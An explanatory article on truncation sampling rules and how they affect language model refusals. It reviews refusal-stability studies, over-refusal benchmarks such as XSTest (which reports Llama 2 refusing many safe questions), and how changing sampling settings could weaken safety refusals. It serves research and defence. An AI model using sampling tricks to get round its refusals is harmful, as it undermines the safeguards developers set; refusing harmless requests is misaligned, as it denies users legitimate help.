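# Truncation sampling and its effect on language model refusals

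## How language models choose words and how they refuse

Truncation sampling is a family of methods for generating text with a language model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. A truncation rule removes the unlikely candidates, and the software picks one of the rest at random. Researchers designed these rules to make generated text read better. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a model produces a refusal one word at a time, through the same random procedure as any other text. A rule that changes which words can come next may therefore also change whether the model declines.

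### From scores to words

Language models work in tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of the order of 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains why models produce scores first and probabilities only afterwards. Probabilities must be positive and sum to 1, which is an awkward constraint to impose on a neural network, so the network outputs whatever numbers it likes and a formula called the softmax converts them:

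p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. A temperature above 1 shrinks those differences and flattens the distribution, while a temperature below 1 widens them and sharpens it. As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token.

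The table uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Its last two columns show what happens to A and B if a truncation rule removes C.

| Temperature | A | B | C | A without C | B without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 62.2% | 37.8% |

The model only produces distributions. A separate step, called decoding, turns them into text, and there is more than one way to do it.

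Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response every time, although small rounding differences on graphics processors can change it in practice. Greedy text tends to be flat, and it can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next more probable.

Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one per token, with each piece's length proportional to the token's probability. A computer uses pseudorandom numbers instead of a dart, and a starting value called the seed determines the whole series of numbers. Changing the seed gives a different response to the same prompt. Sampled responses also soon diverge from the greedy one. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, a sampled response matches the greedy one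 for the first seven tokens only about once in 270 attempts.

The problem with plain sampling is the tail of the distribution. The softmax gives every token some probability, even one that would be absurd in context, and no temperature above zero changes that. Aboulalaâ puts the tail's combined probability at a few per cent in a typical case. At 3 per cent per step, the chance that a 500-token response contains no token from the tail is 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. A single bad token can damage the rest of the response, because the model generates each later token from text that includes it.

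Truncation cuts off the tail. At each step, a truncation rule chooses a set of candidate tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. The top-k rule keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, nucleus sampling (also called top-p) keeps the fewest tokens whose combined probability reaches a given threshold, and typical sampling and min-p use other criteria.

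Under any of these rules, the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. In the table, at temperature 1, A is about 2.7 times as probable as B both before and after C is removed. The software cannot draw the removed tokens at that step, so truncation can rule out a continuation that temperature would only make more or less likely.

### Who chooses the settings

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are free to download, can set the temperature and truncation rule however they like. With a hosted model, an application's developer may send these settings with each request, and the serving software fills in defaults for any that are left out. A person typing into a chat window usually can't change the settings and may not know they exist.

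Some providers also don't let developers change the sampling settings on certain models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, like Opus 4.7 before it, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, while the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts custom values. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lists temperature and top-p as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

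The risk that users will weaken a model's refusals by changing its sampling settings applies mainly to open-weight models and to hosted models that still expose those settings. Even when a provider fixes the settings, refusals remain subject to chance if the values it chooses leave any randomness in how tokens are chosen.

### A refusal is a sampled response

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This base model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark of unsafe requests, describe the two usual steps after pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good responses, and preference optimization pushes it towards the responses that human or automated raters prefer. Developers use both steps to teach the model which requests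 to refuse.

Developers decide which requests their models should refuse, and they change this from one version to the next. Xie and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 fulfilled 12 per cent of their unsafe requests, while its Llama 3 successor fulfilled 35 per cent. For Google's models, the rate fell from 33 per cent for Gemini Pro to 7 per cent for Gemini 1.5. These models are old, but the results show that a refusal rate reflects the developer's policy as well as its technical achievement.

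Training of this kind adjusts the model's probabilities but does not change the decoding procedure. A chat model refuses a request by generating a string such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", token by token. The wording can be very regular. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, refused 91 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals opened with the same few words.

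Since a refusal is a string, it has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole response. Adding this up over all the responses that amount to a refusal gives the probability that the model refuses:

P(refusal | x) = Σ_(y in R) Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, R is the set of all refusing responses, y is one of those responses, and y_t is its t-th token. Under greedy decoding, the probability of refusal is either 0 or 1, because only one response can occur. Under plain sampling, it is strictly between 0 and 1, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Even a very well-trained model therefore has some chance of answering a request that it nearly always declines. Truncation can raise the probability of refusal to 1 by removing every response that answers the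 request, and in principle it can also lower it to 0.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful prompts. Each model answered each of 876 prompts 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

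That figure overstates the role of chance in the draw. At temperature 0, where the five seeds should give identical responses, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts still changed label, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and inconsistent labelling. At temperature 1 the range was 13 to 24 per cent. Sampling therefore explains much of the difference between the two temperatures, but not the whole headline figure. The instability was also concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Of 112 such requests, 89 per cent failed Larsen's stability test, which requires at least 16 of the 20 responses to carry the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm failed it. Responses seem to vary most where training left the policy unclear, so results for song lyrics are a poor guide to how consistently models refuse requests for weapons.

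Some refusals come from outside the model's sampling process. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs alongside safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check for prohibited content. When a classifier declines a request, the response includes a machine-readable code marking it as a refusal, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. That code is not sampled from the model's vocabulary, and this kind of refusal does not depend on the model generating an apology.

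### How researchers measure refusals

A test of refusals needs prompts that a model should decline. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections Larsen drew from, consist of such prompts. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 categories of harm. Xie and colleagues spread them evenly because they found that earlier collections had many prompts about fraud and sexual content but far fewer about self-harm.

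A test with only harmful prompts would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, so researchers also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. The safe questions include where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. The test also contains 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing safe ones, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. A model that relies only on the word "kill" would treat both questions the same way and get one wrong.

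When XSTest was new, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. That result is now of historical interest, and the test may be getting easy. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions the concern that its prompts no longer challenge the best models. A low over-refusal score on XSTest today is therefore weak evidence that a safety measure doesn't make a model refuse safe requests.

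Researchers then have to label the responses. The simplest method, searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", works badly because a response can apologize and then give the instructions anyway, or open with "Sure" and contain nothing useful. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels and scored automatic methods against them using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. Phrase matching scored 37.3, GPT-4o prompted as a judge scored 78.9, and a much smaller model they trained for the task scored 81.0.

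Model judges are better, but they sometimes disagree with one another. Larsen's two judges gave the same label 89 per cent of the time. Across the 20 runs with Llama 3.1 8B, 32 per cent of prompts received more than one label from one judge, and 27 per cent did from the other. Howard and colleagues take the majority vote of three judges, which should reduce the effect of any single judge's quirks. When the same judge compares two sampling settings, its bias does little harm if it affects both equally. But a judge may misread text sampled at high temperature more often, because that text is stranger than text sampled at low temperature.

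Deciding what to count is harder. A response can lack a refusal without giving harmful help, since it may answer a harmless question, wander off the subject or be gibberish. Xie and colleagues label a response as fulfilment only if it contains substantial content that assists with the unsafe request. They label everything else, including nonsense, as a refusal.

Howard and colleagues instead measure whether sampling preserves the refusals that a model would give under greedy decoding. Greedy-refusal preservation is the share of sampled responses that are still coherent refusals, among prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. Gibberish does not count as preserved, so a garbled response to a harmful prompt is a failure by this measure but a success by the other definition. This mismatch matters most at high temperatures, where garbled responses are most common. Greedy-refusal preservation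 also penalizes the loss of mistaken refusals. If a model wrongly refuses the question about Minecraft under greedy decoding and then answers it when sampled, the score goes down even though the answer helps the user and harms no one.

If a well-trained model gives most of its probability to refusing, truncation should discard harmful answers first, because it removes unlikely tokens. It is not obvious why it would ever expose an unsafe answer. If it can, the practical question is whether a decoding method can favour safe answers without making the text worse or making the model refuse harmless requests.

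## Truncation rules and contrastive decoding, and how well they write

Truncation rules differ only in how they choose the candidate set, C. The rescaling that follows is the same for all of them:

p′_i = p_i / Σ_(j in C) p_j for tokens in C, and 0 for every other token

A small example shows how much the rules' choices can differ. Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow the weather will be", and the model gives probabilities to only six words: sunny 0.40, cold 0.25, warm 0.15, wet 0.10, odd 0.07 and purple 0.03. This example lacks the long tail of unlikely words in a real vocabulary, where most problems arise, but the arithmetic is the same. The table applies the rules explained below to this distribution at temperature 1.

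| Rule and setting | Cut-off in this example | Words kept | Chance of "sunny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | none | all six | 40% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | three likeliest words | sunny, cold, warm | 50% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | combined probability of 0.9 | sunny, cold, warm, wet | 44% |
| Typical, mass 0.4 | closest to average surprise | cold, warm | 0% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.05 | probability above 0.05 | all but purple | 41% |
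| Eta, ε = 0.05 | probability above 0.049 | all but purple | 41% |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | probability of at least 0.04 | all but purple | 41% |
| P-less | probability of at least 0.261 | sunny | 100% |
| Min-k | steepest weighted drop | sunny | 100% |

The epsilon and eta settings here are far higher than anyone would use in practice. A realistic threshold would keep all six words.

### Top-k and top-p

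In a 2018 paper on story generation, Fan and colleagues proposed top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Its weakness is that k is fixed, while the number of sensible next tokens varies. For example, a k of 50 includes dozens of bad tokens after "The capital of France is" but excludes thousands of good ones after "The".

Holtzman and colleagues addressed this with nucleus sampling, or top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020). Their rule fixes the combined probability of the candidate set and lets its size vary. With the tokens sorted so that p_(1) is the largest probability, the rule keeps the first j tokens, where j is the smallest number for which

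p_(1) + p_(2) + … + p_(j) ≥ p

Users often set p to 0.9 or 0.95. A few tokens reach this threshold when the model's probability is concentrated on them, but the set can become very large when the probability is spread out.

Top-p has a less obvious failure when the model is confident. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the example of a document that starts with "Donald". The large version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p at 0.95, "Trump" alone reaches the threshold, so top-p discards every other token, including the names of other Donalds. In general, top-p can discard a token with a probability of almost 1 − p, here 5 per cent, which is high for a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

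High temperature causes the opposite problem. At temperature 2, the six weather words have probabilities of about 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.08. Top-p at 0.9 now takes five words to reach its threshold, so it includes "odd". In a real vocabulary, a flatter distribution can add thousands of tokens.

### Locally typical sampling

Top-k and top-p both assume that the likeliest tokens are the ones to keep. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, question this, because very probable text is often dull or repetitive. They start from information theory, which measures the information in a word by its surprisal, −log p. A predictable word carries little information and an unexpected word carries a lot. The average surprisal over a whole distribution is its entropy:

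H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Psycholinguists have found that speakers tend to avoid words with very high or very low information. Meister and colleagues therefore propose that each word in natural text should have a surprisal close to the entropy at that point. They illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that result would be surprising because a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

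The software computes H, sorts the tokens by the distance |−log p_i − H| from smallest to largest, and takes tokens from the top of the list until their combined probability reaches a chosen mass, τ. For the weather words, H is 1.52, using natural logarithms. "Cold" has a surprisal of 1.39, only 0.13 away. "Warm" is 0.38 away, and "sunny" is 0.60 away because it is too predictable. With τ at 0.4, the rule keeps "cold" and "warm" and drops "sunny", the most likely word. With τ at 0.9, it keeps the same four words as top-p.

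Meister and colleagues point out that the rule does not ban probable words, because when the model is nearly certain, the entropy is low and only high-probability tokens have a surprisal close to it. They also found that in human-written text, the gap between a word's surprisal and the model's entropy clusters around zero. That supports the premise as a description of whole texts, but it doesn't show that "sunny" is a bad choice in any particular sentence. Hewitt and colleagues object that the rule can remove the most probable words and that, like top-p, it discards good tokens once others have reached the required total probability.

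### Truncation as undoing smoothing

According to Hewitt and colleagues, models give probability to bad tokens because of how they are trained. The training loss for each token in the text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This loss approaches infinity as p approaches zero, so it is extremely large when a token appears that the model gave almost no probability. Spreading a little probability over every token avoids such losses.

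Older language models counted how often each word followed a short phrase. Most combinations never occurred in the data, so statisticians deliberately added a small probability for every word, a practice called smoothing. Hewitt and colleagues show that text sampled from such a model is locally coherent until the software draws a word that only the smoothing made possible. The resulting phrase never occurred in the data, so the probabilities for the next word come only from the smoothing, and the text becomes nonsense.

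Their proposal is that a neural model behaves as if it mixed two distributions:

P_model = λ P_true + (1 − λ) Q

Suppose a model's distribution is a mixture of P_true, the real distribution of language, and Q, which is close to uniform over the vocabulary, with a weight λ on P_true that is close to 1. Truncation is then "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the tokens with nonzero probability under P_true. Cutting too little leaves in tokens that come only from Q, while cutting too much loses some of the variety of real language.

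The mixture limits how probable a bad token can be. If λ is at least 0.8, Q is uniform and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, smoothing alone can give a token a probability of at most 0.2/50,000, or 0.000004. Under these assumptions, a token with a probability of 4 per cent can't be noise, so top-p is wrong to discard it. This suggests the simplest rule, epsilon sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold ε.

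Epsilon sampling fails when many continuations are plausible. Imagine 2,000 equally good next words, each with a probability of 0.0005. A threshold of 0.0009 would reject all of them, and the software would have to fall back on a default such as the single likeliest token. Eta sampling corrects this by lowering the threshold when the entropy is high:

η = min(ε, α exp(−H))

The quantity exp(−H) is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. Hewitt and colleagues set α to the square root of ε because this worked well in their experiments. For the 2,000 words, exp(−H) is 0.0005 and α is 0.03, so the threshold falls to 0.000015 and the rule keeps every word.

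Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is an idealization. They say its most tenuous assumption is probably that models estimate high-entropy distributions better than low-entropy ones. The account also doesn't cover tokens that are fluent and true to the training text but undesirable for some other reason. Those tokens belong to P_true, so even perfect desmoothing would keep them.

### Min-p

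Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures. The software finds the largest probability in the distribution, p_max, multiplies it by a base value b, and keeps every token that reaches the result:

C = {i : p_i ≥ b × p_max}

They recommend a b of 0.05 to 0.1. For the weather words, a b of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.04, which removes only "purple". If the top token had a probability of 0.9, the threshold would rise to 0.09.

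Min-p is stricter than top-p when the model is confident. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of five tokens with probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 per cent. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first, because its threshold is a tenth of the highest probability, or 8 per cent. By Hewitt's reasoning, removing the second token is a mistake, since a token with a probability of 7 per cent can't be noise.

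The benefit appears at higher temperatures. In another of their examples, a sentence describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4 per cent. Top-p raises it only to 38.2 per cent, so most draws would still produce a different word. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9 per cent, and "sunlight".

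The protection weakens as temperature rises. Dividing the logits by T replaces the ratio p_i/p_max with its T-th root. If the software applies temperature before truncation, as most does according to Nguyen and colleagues, a token is kept when its ratio at temperature 1 is at least b^T. With b at 0.1, that threshold is 10 per cent when T is 1, 1 per cent when T is 2 and 0.1 per cent when T is 3. At temperature 1, "purple" has 7.5 per cent of the probability of "sunny", so it is removed at that temperature but kept at temperature 2.

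### P-less and min-k

Every rule so far needs a setting, and the best setting may depend on the task. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, remove it by computing the threshold from the distribution itself:

C = {i : p_i ≥ Σ_j p_j²}

The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution match. Tan and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a random guess is correct, if the model's distribution is the best available estimate of which token is right. The sum can't exceed the largest probability, so the candidate set always contains at least one token. The threshold also falls as the distribution flattens. For the weather words, it is 0.261 at temperature 1, which keeps only "sunny", and 0.193 at temperature 2, which also keeps "cold".

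As that example suggests, p-less can be very strict. Tan and colleagues offer a relaxed version for when variety matters more, but its threshold differs from the original by less than 1/(V − 1), where V is the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens that is about 0.00001, so the two versions should behave differently only when the distribution is extremely flat. They tested p-less on reasoning and story writing at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and report that it lost much less quality at high temperatures than older rules did and that human raters preferred its stories.

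Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, look for a cliff in the logits. The software sorts them so that l_1 is the largest, and for each position i computes

w_i = (l_i − l_(i+1)) / (R × i)

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest logits in the vocabulary. It cuts the list at the position with the largest w_i. Dividing by i favours cliffs near the top, and strongly so: a drop after the second token has to be more than twice as large as the drop after the first to win. In the weather example, the cut falls right after "sunny".

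If the logits are almost flat, the software keeps up to τ/R tokens, rounded down, if that is more than it would otherwise keep. With the default τ of 3, this can change the result only when R is 1.5 or less, which should be rare.

Ding and colleagues prove that temperature does not move the cliff, since it scales every drop and the range R by the same factor. Their proof doesn't cover the fallback, which would grow with temperature if the software computed it from scaled logits. Their algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the candidate set before it applies temperature. Temperature also has no effect on which tokens any other rule keeps, including min-p, if the software truncates first. Min-k is special because its cliff stays in the same place whichever step comes first.

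### Contrastive decoding

Li and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with contrastive decoding, which uses two models. The idea is that a small, weak model has the same bad habits as a large one, such as repetition and vagueness, but has them more severely. Subtracting the weak model's log-probability from the strong model's should cancel some of the shared faults:

score(i) = log p_strong(i) − log p_weak(i)

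The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and this makes it dangerous on its own. A token that the strong model considers very unlikely can still get a high score if the weak model considers it less likely still. Li and colleagues therefore score only the tokens that pass a plausibility test:

C = {i : p_strong(i) ≥ α × max_j p_strong(j)}

The next table adds an invented weak model to the weather example, with α at 0.1.

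| Word | Strong model | Weak model | Score | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 | yes |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | yes |
| warm | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.13 | yes |
| wet | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | yes |
| odd | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 | yes |
| purple | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.10 | no |

Without the test, "purple" would win. With it, the best score belongs to "wet", although the strong model on its own puts "wet" fourth.

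The plausibility test has the same form as min-p, with α in place of b, and the two rules admit the same tokens if both use the same probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. However, contrastive decoding reorders the admitted tokens, while min-p keeps the model's relative probabilities. Researchers have since adapted contrastive decoding's subtraction to favour safe tokens, and the plausibility test limits how far the subtraction can move the text from what the strong model would have written.

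### Evidence on text quality

The clearest finding is that small models need some truncation. Hewitt and colleagues compared rules on four sizes of GPT-2 using MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. A high score requires both good texts and human-like variety. They gave each model the first 35 words of 5,000 web documents and let it write up to 1,024 words. Each rule used the setting that scored best on separate validation data. The scores for untruncated sampling come from earlier work by MAUVE's creators.

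| Method | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated | 0.589 | 0.373 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| Top-p | 0.874 | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Typical | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| Epsilon | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.941 |
| Eta | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.942 |

Truncation has a large effect on the two smaller models' scores and a more modest effect on the others'. Switching between truncation rules never changes a score by more than 0.014. Hewitt and colleagues describe the methods as performing similarly.

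People judged which of two endings more plausibly belonged to the same document as a given opening. Eta sampling beat top-p by 159 judgments to 118, with 17 ties. The difference is statistically significant, though it comes from one model and endings of only 70 tokens.

Hewitt and colleagues found a much larger gap when they prompted the model with repeated text. They took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times, so that a sentence about Jay-Z ended with a string of "and media proprietor". GPT-2 large continued the loop in 47 per cent of its completions with top-p and 56 per cent with typical sampling, against 26 per cent with eta and 23 per cent with epsilon. This fits their criticism of top-p. Inside a loop, the model gives nearly all the probability to the next repeated token, and top-p then removes every token that would break the loop.

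Top-p's strictness can also be useful. When Hewitt and colleagues prompted the model with a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. They suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions. An unlikely token can be welcome variety in one task and a mistake in another, and a rule based only on probabilities cannot separate the two cases.

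Meister and colleagues found even smaller differences between the rules. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on a collection of stories and had people rate its output. Human-written stories averaged 4.12, and every decoding method scored between 4.09 and 4.15, with standard errors of 0.02. Untruncated sampling at temperature 1 scored 4.13. Typical sampling had both the best human rating and the worst MAUVE score (0.78) at τ = 0.2, and the best MAUVE score (0.96) at τ = 0.95. The two measures can easily disagree because MAUVE is sensitive to lost variety, which ratings of individual stories can't detect.

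### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues made much stronger claims for min-p, and ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation. Their main benchmark results come from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

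| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Guessing scores 25 per cent on GPQA, and Mistral 7B barely beats that at any temperature. Its score of 24.6 per cent with min-p therefore shows that it can still name an option, but reveals little about its reasoning. Results for larger models are more informative. At temperature 3, Llama 3.1 70B solved 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems with min-p at 0.2, and almost none with top-p at 0.9. At temperature 0.7, however, it scored above 92 per cent with either rule.

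The paper's appendix also suggests that much of the advantage comes from strictness. With b raised to 0.7, Mistral 7B scored 40 per cent on GSM8K at temperature 3, about the same as with greedy decoding. Tightening older rules also helps. Top-p at 0.5 combined with a top-k of 10 scored 30 per cent at temperature 2, compared with 6 per cent for min-p at its usual settings.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, checked the original evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claim that min-p is superior. Nguyen and colleagues had asked 54 people to rate sets of three stories for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. Their paper left out, without explanation, the ratings for untruncated sampling, which made up a third of all the scores in the public data.

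Schaeffer and colleagues then ran 12 tests on the half of the data with the more permissive settings, comparing min-p with each alternative at each temperature for both quality and diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 5 per cent level. Running 12 tests makes a chance result more likely, and after a standard correction for this, min-p was significantly better in only one test, for quality against untruncated sampling at temperature 3. The original analysis had pooled all the settings into one test. These included top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, so raters found the resulting stories very alike.

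Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models on the GSM8K benchmark, each in a base and a chat version, using about 6,000 hours of GPU time. They tried four sampling methods, 31 temperatures and up to six settings per method, then compared each method's best score after the same number of tuning attempts. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of sampling method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

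The third check concerned stories rated by a language model. Nguyen and colleagues had reported how often each method beat untruncated sampling at temperature 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had been tuned about twice as much as top-p. The min-p paper had also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0 per cent rather than 50.1) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1 rather than 50.4). This selection is a bad sign, but it makes little difference because each score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. A later version of the paper gives the higher score for top-p.

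Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings to their table and withdrawing a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because the search behind that figure had returned many false matches. They also ran a new study in which they used full-length stories, told raters to penalize incoherence, and switched to software that applies temperature before truncation. They say that the library used in the first study applied temperature after truncation, which would have hidden min-p's advantage.

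The new results showed a much larger difference between the methods. At temperature 3, min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 out of 10 for quality, against 1.2 for top-p at 0.9. The order of temperature and truncation can't fully explain the change, because untruncated sampling has no truncation step and its quality score at temperature 3 also fell, from about 6.8 in the first study to 1.0 in the second. The longer stories and stricter instructions may account for some of the change. In the first study, raters gave a plainly broken passage 7 or 8.

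Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p beats other methods only at settings where every method performs below its best. At temperature 1, min-p at 0.1 scored 7.6 for quality, top-p at 0.95 scored 7.2 and untruncated sampling scored 7.2 to 7.4. The min-p paper reports a diversity score of 7.8 for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2, which would be the highest in the study and a reason to accept somewhat lower quality. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.8 from the public data, which is lower than the score for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 1. If they are right, the higher temperature made the stories worse without making them more varied.

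The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Nguyen and colleagues hold the temperature fixed, because users often choose one and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues let every method use its best temperature. Both results can be true. At temperature 2, min-p does better than top-p when both use their usual settings, but neither has been shown to write better text when each uses its best temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures. They limit their conclusions to the evidence they examined, and their own benchmark runs covered only GSM8K.

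In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested the trade-off directly. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each rule on GSM8K and measured both accuracy and the variety of the correct answers. Min-p usually gave more variety at the same accuracy, or higher accuracy with the same variety. This is better evidence for min-p than the headline figures, but it covers only one small model on maths problems.

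### Newer rules and the comparison with greedy decoding

Top-nσ, another recent rule, keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the largest logit. Ding and colleagues extended the comparison to temperature 10. The next table shows GSM8K accuracy for two small chat models.

| Rule | Llama 3 8B, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 10 | Qwen3 4B, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
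| Top-p | 76.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 75.4 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 0.5 |
| Top-nσ | 75.4 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Min-k | 77.4 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

Min-k and top-nσ clearly keep working at temperatures that ruin the output of the older rules. But we can't tell from accuracy whether they leave any useful randomness. A rule that nearly always kept a single token would also be almost unaffected by temperature, because there would rarely be another token to choose. This is a real possibility for min-k, at least on maths problems, because it tends to cut off at early cliffs. Four people compared 200 pairs of texts and preferred min-k in 75 cases and top-nσ in 67, which is not a significant difference.

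The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of rule. Top-p sampling at temperature 3 ruined Llama 3's answers but lowered the score of Qwen3, a newer model, by about one point. Qwen3 probably assigns its most likely tokens such high probabilities that they remain much more likely than the others even at this temperature. Findings from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B may therefore overstate how much truncation matters for current models at ordinary temperatures.

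Greedy decoding, the strictest setting, outperformed sampling on most of the tasks that Song and colleagues tested in *The Good, the Bad, and the Greedy* (2025). Nguyen and colleagues dispute this because min-p beat greedy decoding in every comparison they list. On GPQA, for example, Llama 3.2 3B scored 32.4 per cent with min-p and 27.2 per cent with greedy decoding. But these are the best results from many combinations of temperature and threshold, and GPQA has only 448 questions, so a score can easily move by two points through luck. On GSM8K, which has about three times as many questions, min-p's gains over greedy decoding were 1.0 and 0.2 points.

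The case for sampling is stronger in open-ended writing. Ding and colleagues had a language model compare sampled responses with greedy ones on 500 creative prompts. At temperature 1, top-p won 50 per cent of the time with Llama 3 and 55 per cent with Qwen3, while min-k won 59 and 56 per cent respectively. With 500 prompts, a win rate within about 4 points of 50 could be due to chance, so most of the older rules were indistinguishable from greedy decoding in the quality of a single response.

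The main harm from strict settings is to variety across responses. In the first human study of min-p, tightening top-p from 0.9 to 0.1 at temperature 1 cut the diversity rating from 7.0 to 2.4 and the quality rating from 7.7 to 6.0. Each rating is based on only three stories per setting. Even so, a near-greedy setting that doesn't lower scores on a maths test may be a poor choice for an application that writes fiction.

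## Why a truncation level can let an unsafe answer through

A truncation rule uses only probabilities, so its effect on safety depends on how probable the model makes refusals and harmful answers. In the models researchers have examined, safety training changes those probabilities mostly at the very start of the response.

### Safety training mostly changes the opening

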